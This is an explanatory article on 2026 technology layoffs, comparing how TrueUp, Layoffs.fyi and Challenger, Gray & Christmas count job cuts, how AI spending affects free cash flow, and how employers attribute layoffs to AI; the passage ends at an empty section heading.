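# Technology layoffs in 2026 and the shift toward AI

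## Layoffs, headcount and AI spending: the background

Technology companies cut jobs on a large scale in 2026, and many attributed the cuts to artificial intelligence (AI) or a need for efficiency. By 23 October, layoffs at technology companies had affected 196,349 people worldwide that year, according to a running count by the job-search platform TrueUp, cited in Gonzales's *Tech Layoffs 2026* (2026).

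### What counts as a lost job

A layoff is a dismissal in which the employer removes the job itself. After a dismissal for misconduct, the employer will usually want to fill the post again. An announced cut is an employer's stated plan to shrink by a certain number of staff, which may take years or never be completed. Attrition occurs when people resign or retire and the employer leaves their posts empty. In a voluntary exit programme, the employer offers money to employees who agree to leave. Net headcount change is the number of staff at the end of a period minus the number at the start, so it reflects both departures and hiring.

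Suppose a software company starts January with 1,000 employees, and in March its chief executive announces 200 job cuts over two years. By December the company has dismissed 90 people, another 40 have taken buyouts, and 60 have resigned or retired and not been replaced. It has also hired 120 people, mostly to work on new products, so it ends the year with 930 employees. A newspaper report on the announcement will give the loss as 200, a count of dismissals will give 90, and the annual report will show a fall of 70, and all three figures are correct. If the company had hired 200 people instead of 120, it would have grown by 10 despite laying off 90.

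Published lists of layoffs mix layoffs with net headcount changes and planned cuts. The computer maker Dell appears in lists for 2026 with about 11,000 jobs, which is a net headcount change. According to *The Layoffs List of 2026* (2026), Dell had 97,000 employees at the end of January 2026, 11,000 fewer than a year earlier, and the difference includes attrition as well as layoffs. TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) pointed out that TrueUp's chart for May contained a large block of layoffs at the payments company PayPal, although PayPal reportedly planned to spread the cut of about 4,760 people over two to three years. It was unclear whether anyone would leave in May.

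Headcount figures can also lag behind layoffs. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, cut about 8,000 people in May 2026. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported 75,472 employees as of 30 June, down 1% from a year earlier, but that number still included the 8,000. Most of them would be removed from the headcount by the end of September, so the June figure gave the false impression that hardly anyone had left.

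Totals for "tech layoffs" measure job losses in an industry and are only a rough guide to losses in technical occupations, because trackers classify workers by employer. They count everyone who loses a job at a technology company, including recruiters, lawyers, salespeople and warehouse managers as well as programmers. For this reason, Gonzales warns against reading TrueUp's figure as a count of technical jobs. The same rule leaves out technical staff who work elsewhere, such as programmers at banks. CFO Brew's *Tech layoffs are officially getting hard to count* (2026) reported that the carmaker GM cut hundreds of IT roles in May 2026, which a count limited to technology companies would miss.

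### The hiring surge and what followed

Roger Lee, a start-up founder in San Francisco, has tracked layoffs in a public database, Layoffs.fyi, since the start of the pandemic in March 2020. Its yearly totals include layoffs that companies have announced, the media have reported or he could otherwise verify. He leaves out rumours and thinks the totals are probably too low.

*Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026) summarises Lee's account of the past six years, which starts with the pandemic. Start-ups laid people off in the first months of 2020. Then work, shopping and social life moved online, and technology companies hired heavily from late 2020 through 2021 to meet the demand. Low interest rates helped by making it cheap to raise money for growth. Both conditions reversed in early 2022. Start-ups made most of the cuts at first, and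 the large companies followed in late 2022 and early 2023.

Layoffs.fyi counted over 70,000 tech job losses between March and December 2020 but only about 15,000 in all of 2021, according to Tech.co's *Tech Saw 150K Layoffs in 2022, Passing Early Pandemic Numbers*. The database first put the 2022 total at 153,160, which Morris (2023) cited in the first days of January 2023 in *There's only one time tech layoffs have ever happened faster*. It later raised the figure to 164,969, so a year's total can change after the year ends. IEEE ComSoc's *184K global tech layoffs in 2025 to date* (2025) gives the revised figure and the total for 2023. By early September, the 2026 count had passed the total for all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026).

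| Year | Layoffs (Layoffs.fyi) | Companies | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, from March | over 70,000 | | Tech.co |
| 2021 | about 15,000 | | Tech.co |
| 2022 | 164,969 | 1,061 | IEEE ComSoc |
| 2023 | 262,682 | 1,186 | IEEE ComSoc |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 551 | Helhoski and VanderKnyff |
| 2025 | 122,549 | 257 | Helhoski and VanderKnyff |
| 2026, to early September | 123,305 | 289 | Free Press Journal |

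If layoffs continued at the pace of the first eight months, this series would reach about 185,000 for 2026, well above 2024 and 2025 but well below 2023. The table excludes TrueUp's figure of 196,349 because the two trackers count differently.

The number of companies making layoffs fell much faster than the number of people laid off. The average company in the database laid off about 155 employees in 2022, about 477 in 2025 and about 427 in 2026. The layoffs began with start-ups running short of money but shifted to fewer, larger employers, so the decisions of a handful of firms now strongly affect the yearly total.

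The technology industry laid off more than a quarter of a million people in 2023, the peak year, when AI models could do far less than they can now. A correction after overhiring can therefore produce layoffs on this scale without AI as a cause. Overhiring becomes a less convincing explanation over time, though, because a company that has cut its staff several times since 2022 should have little surplus from 2021 left to remove.

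### Capital expenditure and free cash flow

The amount these companies spend on equipment has also changed since 2023. The largest technology companies' capital expenditure, meaning spending on assets that last for years, now goes mostly to data centres and the chips inside them.

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the capital spending forecasts that four large technology companies gave with their results in late October 2026. Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion in the year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. In January their plans had totalled a little over $640 billion, including an estimate for Microsoft. Amazon's capital spending in 2025 was $128 billion, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Quiroz-Gutierrez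 (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, also counts SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and gets a total of up to $828 billion for the year.

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capital expenditure. It can differ widely from profit, because accountants spread the cost of a long-lived asset over its useful life. If a company pays $6 million for servers that will last six years, its free cash flow falls by the full $6 million at the start, while its profit is about $1 million lower in each of the six years. Alphabet gives a useful life of six years for most of its servers and networking equipment, and seven to 40 years for its data centres.

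A company can therefore report large profits while it runs down its cash. Alphabet did so in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue at its cloud business doubled to $31 billion, as Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, reported, and the company as a whole earned $26.2 billion. Its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion. Capital expenditure came to 121% of the cash from operations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, and Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the same quarter. (An inventory bill and a European Commission fine also weighed on the cash figure.)

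Amazon's case is starker. Amazon (2026) reported a record operating margin of 13.9% for that quarter, and its operating cash flow over twelve months rose 29% to $168.3 billion. But its free cash flow for those twelve months was negative $42.4 billion, down from positive $14.8 billion a year earlier, a change the company attributed primarily to investment in AI. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year.

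This partly explains why a business with record revenue might want a smaller payroll. Wages are an operating cost, so once a company has paid any severance, each dollar it saves on them raises both its profit and its free cash flow. Wages are also among the few large costs that managers can reduce quickly. Much of the spending on data centres is hard to stop at short notice. Alphabet alone had future purchase commitments of $924 billion at the end of September. The servers a company buys in 2026 will also keep reducing its profit into the 2030s, however the AI business turns out.

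Margins can fall even while sales grow quickly. In its third-quarter results Meta (2026) reported revenue up 26% on the year and costs up 68%, and its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value on 30 October, partly over fears about AI spending. A chief executive who does not want to slow the building programme has an obvious reason to show investors restraint in other spending.

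Microsoft fits this account less well. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it was the only one of the five big spenders with positive free cash flow in the third quarter. Its revenue rose 19% and its net income 32%, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). It still reduced its staff in 2026, so a shortage of cash cannot be the only reason for the reductions.

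### Three ways AI can lead to a layoff

Layoffs.fyi keeps a separate list of layoffs that the company or the press attributed to AI. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes layoffs made to fund investment in AI, to replace people with AI, or to respond to a market that AI has disrupted. The third category includes firms that cut staff because their customers switched to AI products. The large employers that made most of the cuts in 2026 were mostly growing, so the dispute about them is whether they were replacing people with AI, funding investment in it, or giving an untrue reason. By design, Lee's list cannot capture the last possibility, because it relies on the reasons that companies or the press give.

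When people hear that someone lost a job to AI, most think of replacement, meaning that software now does work the dismissed employee used to do. This can happen even when AI cannot do all of anyone's job. If AI tools let eight people do the work of ten, the employer can dismiss two. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, gave this kind of reason when he said that AI was changing how many people the company needed. If he is right, Block should still get the work done after the cuts, the cuts should fall mainly on jobs where AI can do a large share of the tasks, and the company should not have to hire for the same work again a year later.

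A company may lay off employees to free up money for AI, even if no AI model can do their jobs. TechSpot, for example, described Meta's May layoff as an attempt to cut labour costs ahead of more than $100 billion of spending on data centres and hardware.

The need to fund AI is a weak explanation for layoffs at the largest companies, because the savings are small compared with the spending. The *Financial Times* counted nearly 50,000 job cuts at Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft by late July, about 6% of their corporate staff, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars* (2026). If each of those employees cost $300,000 a year in pay, shares and benefits, the cuts would save about $15 billion a year. The same four companies and Alphabet were on course to spend well over $800 billion on AI in 2026, so the savings would cover less than 2% of that spending. Layoffs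 can still soften the fall in margins and free cash flow, and show shareholders that management is watching costs.

AI may also be a pretext for layoffs. A company that hired too many people in 2021, or whose products are selling badly, would have cut jobs anyway, and citing AI makes it look farsighted rather than badly managed. Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that technology executives prefer to speak of efficiency through AI "rather than admit that they overhired". This incentive does not prove that any given company misled people, and companies can also have reason to play down AI's role. When the software company Intuit cut 3,000 jobs, 17% of its workforce, as it reorganised around AI, it said that the layoffs were "not about AI".

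These explanations can overlap. In the same year, a company may still be overstaffed from the pandemic, give its engineers tools that speed up their work, and run short of cash for chips. It will probably mention AI when it announces layoffs, whichever of the three mattered most. Telling them apart requires looking at which jobs were cut, what happened to the work afterwards, and where the company was spending its money before the announcement.

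## How the figure of 196,000 was counted

TrueUp's 196,349 is one of several widely differing running totals of technology layoffs. IANS's *Global tech sector records over 1.63 lakh layoffs this year to date* (2026) reported that technology companies worldwide had announced 163,427 layoffs by early August (a lakh is 100,000). Layoffs.fyi's worldwide total was 123,305 almost four weeks later. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which covers only employers based in the United States, had counted 178,450 by the end of November, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). The trackers' rules differ on which companies count as technology companies, how much proof a layoff needs and whether planned cuts are included.

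### TrueUp

TrueUp's tracker covers technology companies worldwide and counts the people affected by each cut that a company announces or the press reports. According to CFO Brew, the total includes both people already laid off and people included in announced cuts. Some may have left in January, while others may be working out a notice period or may not yet know that their employer plans to cut their jobs.

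The monthly figures are based on when companies announce layoffs, not when employees leave. TrueUp counted about 18,600 layoffs in April, including those at Meta and Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Meta had announced its cut by then but did not carry it out until May.

TrueUp also defines technology companies broadly. Gonzales names eBay, Netflix and Electronic Arts among the companies that announced cuts in October, so the count includes an online marketplace, a streaming service and a video game publisher. It covers all jobs cut at such companies, whether or not they are technical.

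A single entry can shift the total noticeably. TrueUp listed 30,000 layoffs at the software company Oracle, while in September Layoffs.fyi listed close to 21,000. The difference of about 9,000 is nearly 5% of TrueUp's total for the year.

### Layoffs.fyi

Roger Lee's database, Layoffs.fyi, is also worldwide, but he enters only layoffs he can verify and links each one to its source. It holds more than 4,400 layoffs at more than 2,900 companies since March 2020. On the home page, *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker*, Lee asks readers to report any that are missing. He will often miss a small company that dismisses 15 people without a press release.

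His definition of the industry is at least as broad as TrueUp's. Free Press Journal's list of companies from the database for 2026 includes the electric carmaker Lucid Motors, the Indian food-delivery service Zomato and the property site Zillow. It also includes employers based outside the United States, such as ASML in the Netherlands, Ericsson in Sweden and WiseTech in Australia.

A verified entry in this database has a source that supports the number, but Lee has not necessarily checked that the people left or that the employer dismissed them. The 11,000 listed for Dell, for instance, matches the company's net change in headcount, which includes attrition.

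For 2025, TrueUp counted about 246,000 people, and Layoffs.fyi counted 122,606, about half as many. (The table above gives 122,549, from a slightly different version of the Layoffs.fyi count.) A few disputed entries could hardly explain the gap. TrueUp probably includes many smaller layoffs that Lee misses or cannot confirm, but only a company-by-company comparison could confirm this.

The two trackers' totals were closer in the spring of 2026. TrueUp had counted 135,700 by mid-May, and Layoffs.fyi 116,739 by early June. Much of both totals came from very large layoffs, such as those at Amazon and Meta, which every tracker includes.

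### Challenger, Gray & Christmas

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm, which employers pay to help the people they dismiss find new work. It has published counts of job cuts in the United States since 1989. Its monthly report covers 30 industries, including technology, and counts the cuts that employers say they will make. The firm's *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) opens with the job cuts that "U.S.-based employers announced" that month.

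The exchange operator CME Group (2026) says in its investor guide to the series that the count draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. Larger US employers must file a WARN notice with the state before a big layoff, so a company can enter the count without attracting press coverage.

CME Group advises caution in reading the result. Challenger does not separate cuts planned for next month from cuts planned for a later year, or layoffs from attrition. Some of the jobs may be vacancies that the employer has decided not to fill, and some cuts may never happen because circumstances change. On the other hand, the count omits jobs that an employer eliminates in small batches over a long period. Challenger notes that some of the reductions will come from people accepting early retirement or a similar offer.

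Planned cuts can stretch over many years. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Blumenfeld mentions this plan under consumer products, an industry that had its highest monthly total since at least 2012.

None of the three layoff totals subtracts hiring. Challenger records hiring plans but reports them separately. In May, technology companies announced 11,250 new positions, more than any other industry, and 38,242 cuts.

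### Two different numbers for May

The figure of about 29,000 technology layoffs in May 2026, which often appears alongside TrueUp's total for the year, comes from Layoffs.fyi, not TrueUp. IANS's *Tech layoffs cross 1 lakh in 2026 so far* (2026) reported the exact count, 28,889, in early June, along with a figure of 10,577 for May 2025. By mid-May, TrueUp had counted nearly 16,000 layoffs for the month.

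Challenger's 38,242 for the same month is harder to reconcile with 28,889, because the higher count covers only the United States and the lower one is worldwide. Challenger also counted 123,653 technology cuts in the United States for January to May, while Layoffs.fyi's worldwide count was 116,739 a few days later. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) gives a United States total of 154,445 for all of 2025, about a quarter more than Layoffs.fyi's worldwide total.

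Part of the explanation is that Challenger's count can include jobs outside the United States. The firm assigns each cut to the place of the layoff or to the company's headquarters, depending on what the announcement says. If a Californian company announces 4,000 job cuts without saying where, Challenger may count all 4,000 in California, even if some are in Dublin or Bangalore.

The figures for Amazon suggest that this happens on a large scale. Challenger counted 22,291 technology cuts in January, 16,000 of them at Amazon, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026). Layoffs.fyi's worldwide entry for Amazon was 17,267 for the year to early September. Unless almost everyone Amazon laid off worked in the United States, the American count must include people in other countries. The May figures fit this pattern. California had 35,101 of the month's 97,006 cuts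 across all industries, and Meta, Intuit, PayPal and the network-equipment maker Cisco, all on IANS's list of the month's big layoffs, have their headquarters there.

The sources also affect the count, because official notices cover employers that journalists never write about, and Lee leaves out whatever he cannot confirm. Challenger also counts buyouts and unfilled posts. A count of people laid off should exclude these, although the Dell entry shows that Layoffs.fyi does not always exclude them either.

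Differences in industry boundaries have the opposite effect, making the gap larger than it first appears. Challenger has separate categories for electronics, telecommunications and financial technology (FinTech). Adding these to its technology figure would raise the count for January to May from 123,653 to about 136,000. The FinTech category had 5,731 cuts in May, after fewer than 700 in the previous four months combined, so it probably includes PayPal's cuts.

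In May 2025, Challenger counted 10,598 technology cuts and Layoffs.fyi counted 10,577. The near match was a coincidence. One count left out foreign companies, the other left out unverified layoffs, and the omissions were about the same size that month.

### PayPal: one plan, entered at once

In May, PayPal announced a plan to cut about 4,760 jobs over two to three years. The cuts affect almost 20% of its workforce, so the company had roughly 24,000 employees at the time.

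The trackers counted PayPal's layoffs without waiting for employees to leave. TrueUp recorded a large block of them in May, and by early September Layoffs.fyi listed at least about 4,000. If PayPal cut the jobs at an even pace, roughly 530 to 790 people would have left by then. About 1,060 to 1,590 would have left by the end of December, with at least two-thirds of the cuts still to come in 2027, 2028 and perhaps 2029.

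| | If the plan takes two years | If it takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs removed per month | about 198 | about 132 |
| Removed by early September 2026 | about 790 | about 530 |
| Removed by the end of 2026 | about 1,590 | about 1,060 |
| Still to come after 2026 | about 3,170 | about 3,700 |

The even pace is an assumption. PayPal could dismiss most of the people in the first few months, which would make the entry nearly right. It could also make much of the cut by not replacing people who resign, since a company of that size loses some employees every month. The trackers would then have recorded thousands of layoffs that never took place, even though PayPal reached its planned size.

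If PayPal announces 1,500 layoffs in 2027, whoever maintains the tracker must work out whether those jobs are among the 4,760 already counted or additional to them. That person could easily count them twice, because a news report may not mention the older plan. If a new chief executive drops the plan halfway, there may be no announcement to prompt a correction.

PayPal's 4,760 layoffs are only about 2.4% of TrueUp's yearly total of 196,349, but they make up about a sixth of the 28,889 layoffs in May if Layoffs.fyi entered the full number. Counting a plan that spans several years all at once also distorts comparisons between years, because it makes the year of the announcement look worse and the following years look better.

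### Was 2026 worse than 2025?

The three trackers give different answers.

| Tracker | Coverage | What it counts | 2025 | 2026, latest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueUp | Technology companies worldwide | Layoffs and announced reductions | about 246,000 | 196,349 (23 October) |
| Layoffs.fyi | Technology companies worldwide | Layoffs that the media have reported, the company has announced or Lee has otherwise verified | 122,606 | 123,305 (2 September) |
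| Challenger | Technology employers based in the US | Announced plans, including some early retirement offers | 154,445 | 178,450 (end of November) |

TrueUp's count of people laid off averaged 663 a day in 2026 up to 23 October, slightly below the 674 a day in 2025. To match the 2025 total, TrueUp would have had to count almost 50,000 more people in the last ten weeks of the year, or about 720 a day.

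Layoffs.fyi points the other way, with four months of the year still to come. Its margin over 2025 was only 699 people on 2 September, however, and the Dell entry alone was 11,000. Without Dell, the database would still have been about 10,000 short of the previous year. (The 2025 total may contain entries of the same kind, so it would be wrong to conclude that the year's layoffs were really lower at that point.)

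Challenger's technology count was up 16% on the first eleven months of 2025. Over the same period, announced cuts in all US industries fell by 41%, from 1,170,821 to 692,510. Much of that fall comes from the federal government, which made very large cuts in 2025. Government cuts fell by 92%, to 23,794. Excluding government from both years, the total fell by about 23%. Retail and warehousing also each announced 77% fewer cuts.

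Technology cuts rose while the total fell, so technology's share of all announced cuts doubled from 13% to 26%. Most of that doubling is due to the fall in the total. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the rise in technology cuts would have increased the share only to 15%.

### A heavy spring and a quieter autumn

Yearly averages don't show how much the layoffs varied from month to month. Both worldwide trackers had a peak in March, when TrueUp counted almost 50,000 people and Layoffs.fyi more than 46,000. Challenger's technology figure for March was 18,720, less than TrueUp's entry for Oracle alone. Although the worldwide trackers suggested that the worst had passed by April, Challenger's count rose to 33,361 that month and to 38,242 in May, the industry's highest monthly total since August 2024.

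After May, all three counts rose more slowly. Challenger's count of technology cuts averaged about 24,700 a month from January to May and about 9,100 a month from June to November. August had 6,103 cuts, the lowest monthly figure of the year up to then (CME Group, 2026), and November was not much higher at 6,949. TrueUp's count rose by about 1,000 people a day up to mid-May and by about 380 a day from then until 23 October. In both series the pace dropped by a little over 60%.

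Because of the same slowdown, the 16% increase that Challenger reports for 2026 comes entirely from the first five months. By the end of May, technology companies had announced 66% more cuts than in the same period of 2025. From June to November they announced about 54,800, 30% fewer than the 78,800 announced in those months a year earlier.

Layoffs.fyi's count slowed so sharply over the summer that the figure is suspicious. It rose from 116,739 in early June to 123,305 in early September, an increase of 6,566, or about 75 people a day. Microsoft alone cut around 4,800 jobs in July, which would leave fewer than 1,800 layoffs at all other technology companies worldwide over those three months. Zillow and the online marketplace Etsy account for about 720 of those.

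A correction to an old entry could explain the low summer count. If Lee had first entered Oracle at 30,000, as TrueUp did, and later lowered the figure to 21,000, the correction would have cancelled out about 9,000 new layoffs. The real number for the summer would then be nearer 15,600. This is a guess, though his large March total makes it plausible.

Layoffs.fyi's count for 2026 is unlikely to reach the 185,000 implied by its average pace up to early September. At the summer's recorded pace, it would end the year at about 132,000, or about 145,000 with the possible Oracle correction. Both totals are above 2025's, but not by the wide margin that the early months suggested.

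News outlets also produce their own tallies. The Indian business channel NDTV Profit counted more than 5,000 technology job cuts for October by combining announced plans, reported figures and tracker entries, according to EconoTimes' *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says* (2026). The estimate is a rough sign that October was quiet, but it cannot be added to any tracker's total because some layoffs would be counted twice.

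### What the 196,000 is good for

TrueUp's figure is a reasonable measure of the job cuts technology companies announced in 2026 up to late October. It is good enough to show that the announced cuts affected about 200,000 people, and it can be compared with TrueUp's own total for 2025.

Comparing counts from different trackers is misleading. TrueUp's 196,349 for 2026 is 60% higher than Layoffs.fyi's 122,606 for 2025, but TrueUp's own count was running slightly below the previous year's. The 2023 peak of 262,682 also comes from Layoffs.fyi. Because TrueUp's count for 2025 was twice as high as Layoffs.fyi's, these figures don't show how TrueUp's 2026 count compares with 2023.

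The figure is also a poor estimate of how many people had lost their jobs by 23 October. Plans such as PayPal's make it too high, and unreported layoffs make it too low. There is no good reason to expect these errors to cancel out, so 196,349 is not a reliable maximum or minimum. It is an even worse measure of how far the industry shrank, because it excludes hiring.

TrueUp's total includes layoffs from any cause. Layoffs at a games publisher that cancels a title are counted the same way as layoffs at a software company that hands its customer support to AI, so the number of layoffs due to AI has to come from another source.

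## What it means when a layoff is blamed on AI

Lee's list of AI-attributed layoffs on Layoffs.fyi groups together cuts made for very different reasons. Suppose a cloud company lays off 1,000 people to help pay for chips, a software firm replaces 1,000 support staff with a chatbot, and a homework-help site lays off 1,000 people because students now ask AI models instead. The list would show 3,000 layoffs attributed to AI, although only the software firm replaced its own staff with AI.

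Other lists have different rules for which layoffs to include. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) includes a company only if the company itself tied the cuts to AI, automation or the "AI era", for instance in a memo from the chief executive or on an earnings call. It leaves out rumours and analysts' later guesses. Duarte's *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (2025) also accepts reports in major media that directly name AI or automation as a cause. By 2 October 2026, that list covered more than 170,000 employees for the year. Its publisher, Programs.com, is a directory of online degrees, many of them in AI.

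### How Challenger assigns a reason

Challenger, Gray & Christmas sorts job cuts by the reason the employer gives. *The A.I. job culling has already begun* (Shin, 2023) reported that AI first appeared among the reasons in May 2023, with 3,900 cuts. The firm's *August 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) lists 26 reasons, from restructuring and bankruptcy to a cattle shortage. The figures for these reasons add up exactly to the 529,914 cuts announced from January to August, so the firm counts each job under only one reason.

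Employers often give more than one reason for a layoff. A company may announce that it is simplifying its structure, that sales are weak and that AI lets smaller teams do more. Challenger's staff then have to pick one reason or divide the jobs between several. With a large employer, that choice can change the number of job cuts attributed to AI by thousands.

Blumenfeld describes two cases from July. The card company Visa announced a 7% cut and attributed it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, so Challenger recorded the cut under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing posts after adopting software from Datavant, a company that advertises its AI tools. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called misleading. Because the hospital had not made clear what the software was, Challenger used a weaker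 label, "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

These labels look the wrong way round given the evidence of replacement. The Montefiore case involved specific posts, a known supplier and a union that said software was taking over the work, whereas Visa spoke in general terms about how work would change. Challenger bases its AI figure on what employers say, and could hardly do better without investigating every employer. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) warns that the figure is not an independent measure of what drove each cut.

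The weaker label also complicates comparisons with 2025. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Pharma and Finance Lead as August 2025 Job Cuts Rise 39%* (2025) attributes 20,219 cuts that year through August to technological updates, a category that included automation and possibly AI, and only 10,375 explicitly to AI. The firm's later technological-updates figure for all of 2025 is also 20,219, so it seems to have stopped using the category after August. Its *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) then attributes 31,039 cuts to AI in October alone. Either companies became more explicit that autumn or Challenger applied the AI label more readily.

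The change in labels makes the growth since then look faster. Job cuts explicitly attributed to AI rose 160%, from 54,694 in the first eleven months of 2025 to 142,393 in the same months of 2026. Including cuts attributed to "technological updates" in both years lowers the increase to about 90%.

### A peak in May and a rebound in November

The table gives Challenger's count for all US industries. Most of the AI figures come from the firm's own reports, but the March figure comes from Trading Economics, the April figure from CME Group, and the October and November figures from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The September figures are calculated from the running totals, and the AI figures for January and February are estimates based on those totals and January's rounded share.

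| Month, 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| February | 48,307 | about 4,700 | about 10% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August | 52,881 | 3,462 | 7% |
| September | 43,281 | 3,961 | 9% |
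| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |

Employers blamed AI for more job cuts than any other reason in each month from March to July. In May alone, they blamed it for more than twice as many cuts as in 2023 and 2024 combined.

Between May and October, monthly cuts attributed to AI fell by 97%, while total cuts fell by 55%. This is probably because the few large employers that had cited AI in the spring had finished announcing their cuts, or because companies changed their wording, rather than because AI became less useful to employers. A single company's plan can greatly change the monthly AI figure. Blumenfeld notes that employers attributed most of May's 5,731 financial technology cuts to AI, so that month's AI total probably includes PayPal's plan, which will take two to three years.

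In November, insurers and makers of consumer products joined technology companies in citing AI as a reason for layoffs, according to Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer. Procter & Gamble named AI among the reasons for shrinking its product-supply workforce, and the insurer Allstate called it a factor in its reductions. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts for all reasons that month, so at least two-thirds of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI came from other industries.

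Procter & Gamble may account for much of the November total, which makes it weaker evidence of a broad spread than it appears. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, recorded 15,790 across all industries, up from 1,380 a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld. If Challenger counted the company's planned cuts under AI, the November rebound came largely from one employer, whose cuts will run until 2030.

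The insurers' 5,711 announced cuts were the industry's highest monthly total on record, slightly above the total for November 2008, during the financial crisis. AI may not be the main cause there either. Ryan Nunn, director of research at the Yale Budget Lab, said in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear* that hiring in finance and insurance had softened a little as companies adopted AI, but that it had softened in the wider labour market too.

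### AI's share of technology layoffs

The 21% covers every industry, including retail and government, but the share for technology companies is much higher. IANS reported that TradingPlatforms, a website about online trading, counted 163,427 technology layoffs worldwide by early August and found AI cited as a factor in 91,215 of them, or 56%.

The site does not specialise in labour statistics, and IANS repeated its totals without explaining how the site decided which layoffs to count as AI-related. The site appears to have compiled announcements and news reports, much as the layoff trackers do, since it gives figures for individual companies, such as roughly 620 people at the Israeli software maker Monday.com. Its test, that AI was "a factor" in the layoff, is also looser than Challenger's, because a layoff can have several factors but Challenger records only one reason for each job cut.

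TradingPlatforms counted 25,254 layoffs at Oracle, about 15% of the total. If the site classified all of them as AI-related, moving Oracle to another category would lower the share of layoffs attributed to AI from 56% to 40%.

Challenger's data offer a rough check. Through July, the firm had attributed 112,713 cuts to AI, and technology companies had announced 149,023 cuts for all reasons. Andy Challenger said at the time that AI-related cuts had been limited outside technology. In health care, the firm had recorded only one AI-attributed layoff, of 39 people at a telehealth company. If three-quarters of the AI-attributed cuts were at technology companies, AI's share of the industry's cuts would be about 57%, close to TradingPlatforms' figure. If all of them were, it would be 76%. Challenger's finding that AI accounted for 24% of cuts across the whole economy through July is therefore compatible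 with a share of more than half in technology.

The share also depends heavily on when someone calculates it. Even if every AI-attributed cut in Challenger's series had been at a technology company, AI would account for at most 37% of the industry's cuts in January and February. The maximum is 87% for March to July and 39% for August to October. An estimate from early March should therefore be far lower than one from August, even if the same compiler uses the same rules.

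January's figures also show how much the attribution rule matters. Amazon announced 16,000 cuts that month, but Challenger attributed only about 7,600 cuts across the economy to AI, so it must have listed more than half of Amazon's under other reasons. A list based on press attributions could count all 16,000 as AI cuts and roughly triple the month's figure.

### The case that companies exaggerate AI's role

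AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons. Companies may do this to avoid admitting that they overhired, as the economist Enrico Moretti suggested, or to please shareholders. Peter Cappelli, a management scholar, told CFO Brew that some of the announcements are just spin, "the kind of thing investors want to hear". A smaller payroll can also look like proof that a company is getting value out of AI, which Zhao, another specialist in the same article, said executives are under pressure to show.

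Cappelli also doubts that AI can yet replace many people. He thinks language models can take over single tasks but not entire roles, and that companies have to redesign work, a messy and often expensive process, before they gain much. AI can still let a team shrink without taking over anyone's whole job, but his argument casts doubt on layoffs that come before the redesign. Visa, for instance, said that AI *would* reshape work, and a company that cuts staff on that basis is relying on savings it has yet to make.

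Zhao offers an explanation that doesn't assume companies are being deceptive. He thinks many of the layoffs shift resources within a company, which may cut staff in one product area to fund another where it plans to use more AI. Andy Challenger took a similar view in May, when his firm published its April figures. Regardless of whether individual jobs are being replaced by AI, he said in a statement quoted by CBS News (2026), "the money for those roles is."

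A company can truthfully say it is cutting jobs because of AI even when software has not taken over the work, and many people will wrongly conclude that it has. The statement is misleading, but it isn't AI washing in the strict sense, which means blaming AI for layoffs when it had no real part in the decision. Critics who use the term for both make AI washing seem more common than the evidence supports.

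One way to judge an announcement is to ask which work the company expects AI to change. The publication Human Resources Director argues that if a company cannot name that work, its plan looks a lot like plain cost-cutting. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told the publication that she does not see evidence in the labour data that AI is replacing workers en masse. Her observation counts against the most sweeping claims about replacement, but it doesn't show whether a particular employer is being honest.

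### Do investors reward an AI story?

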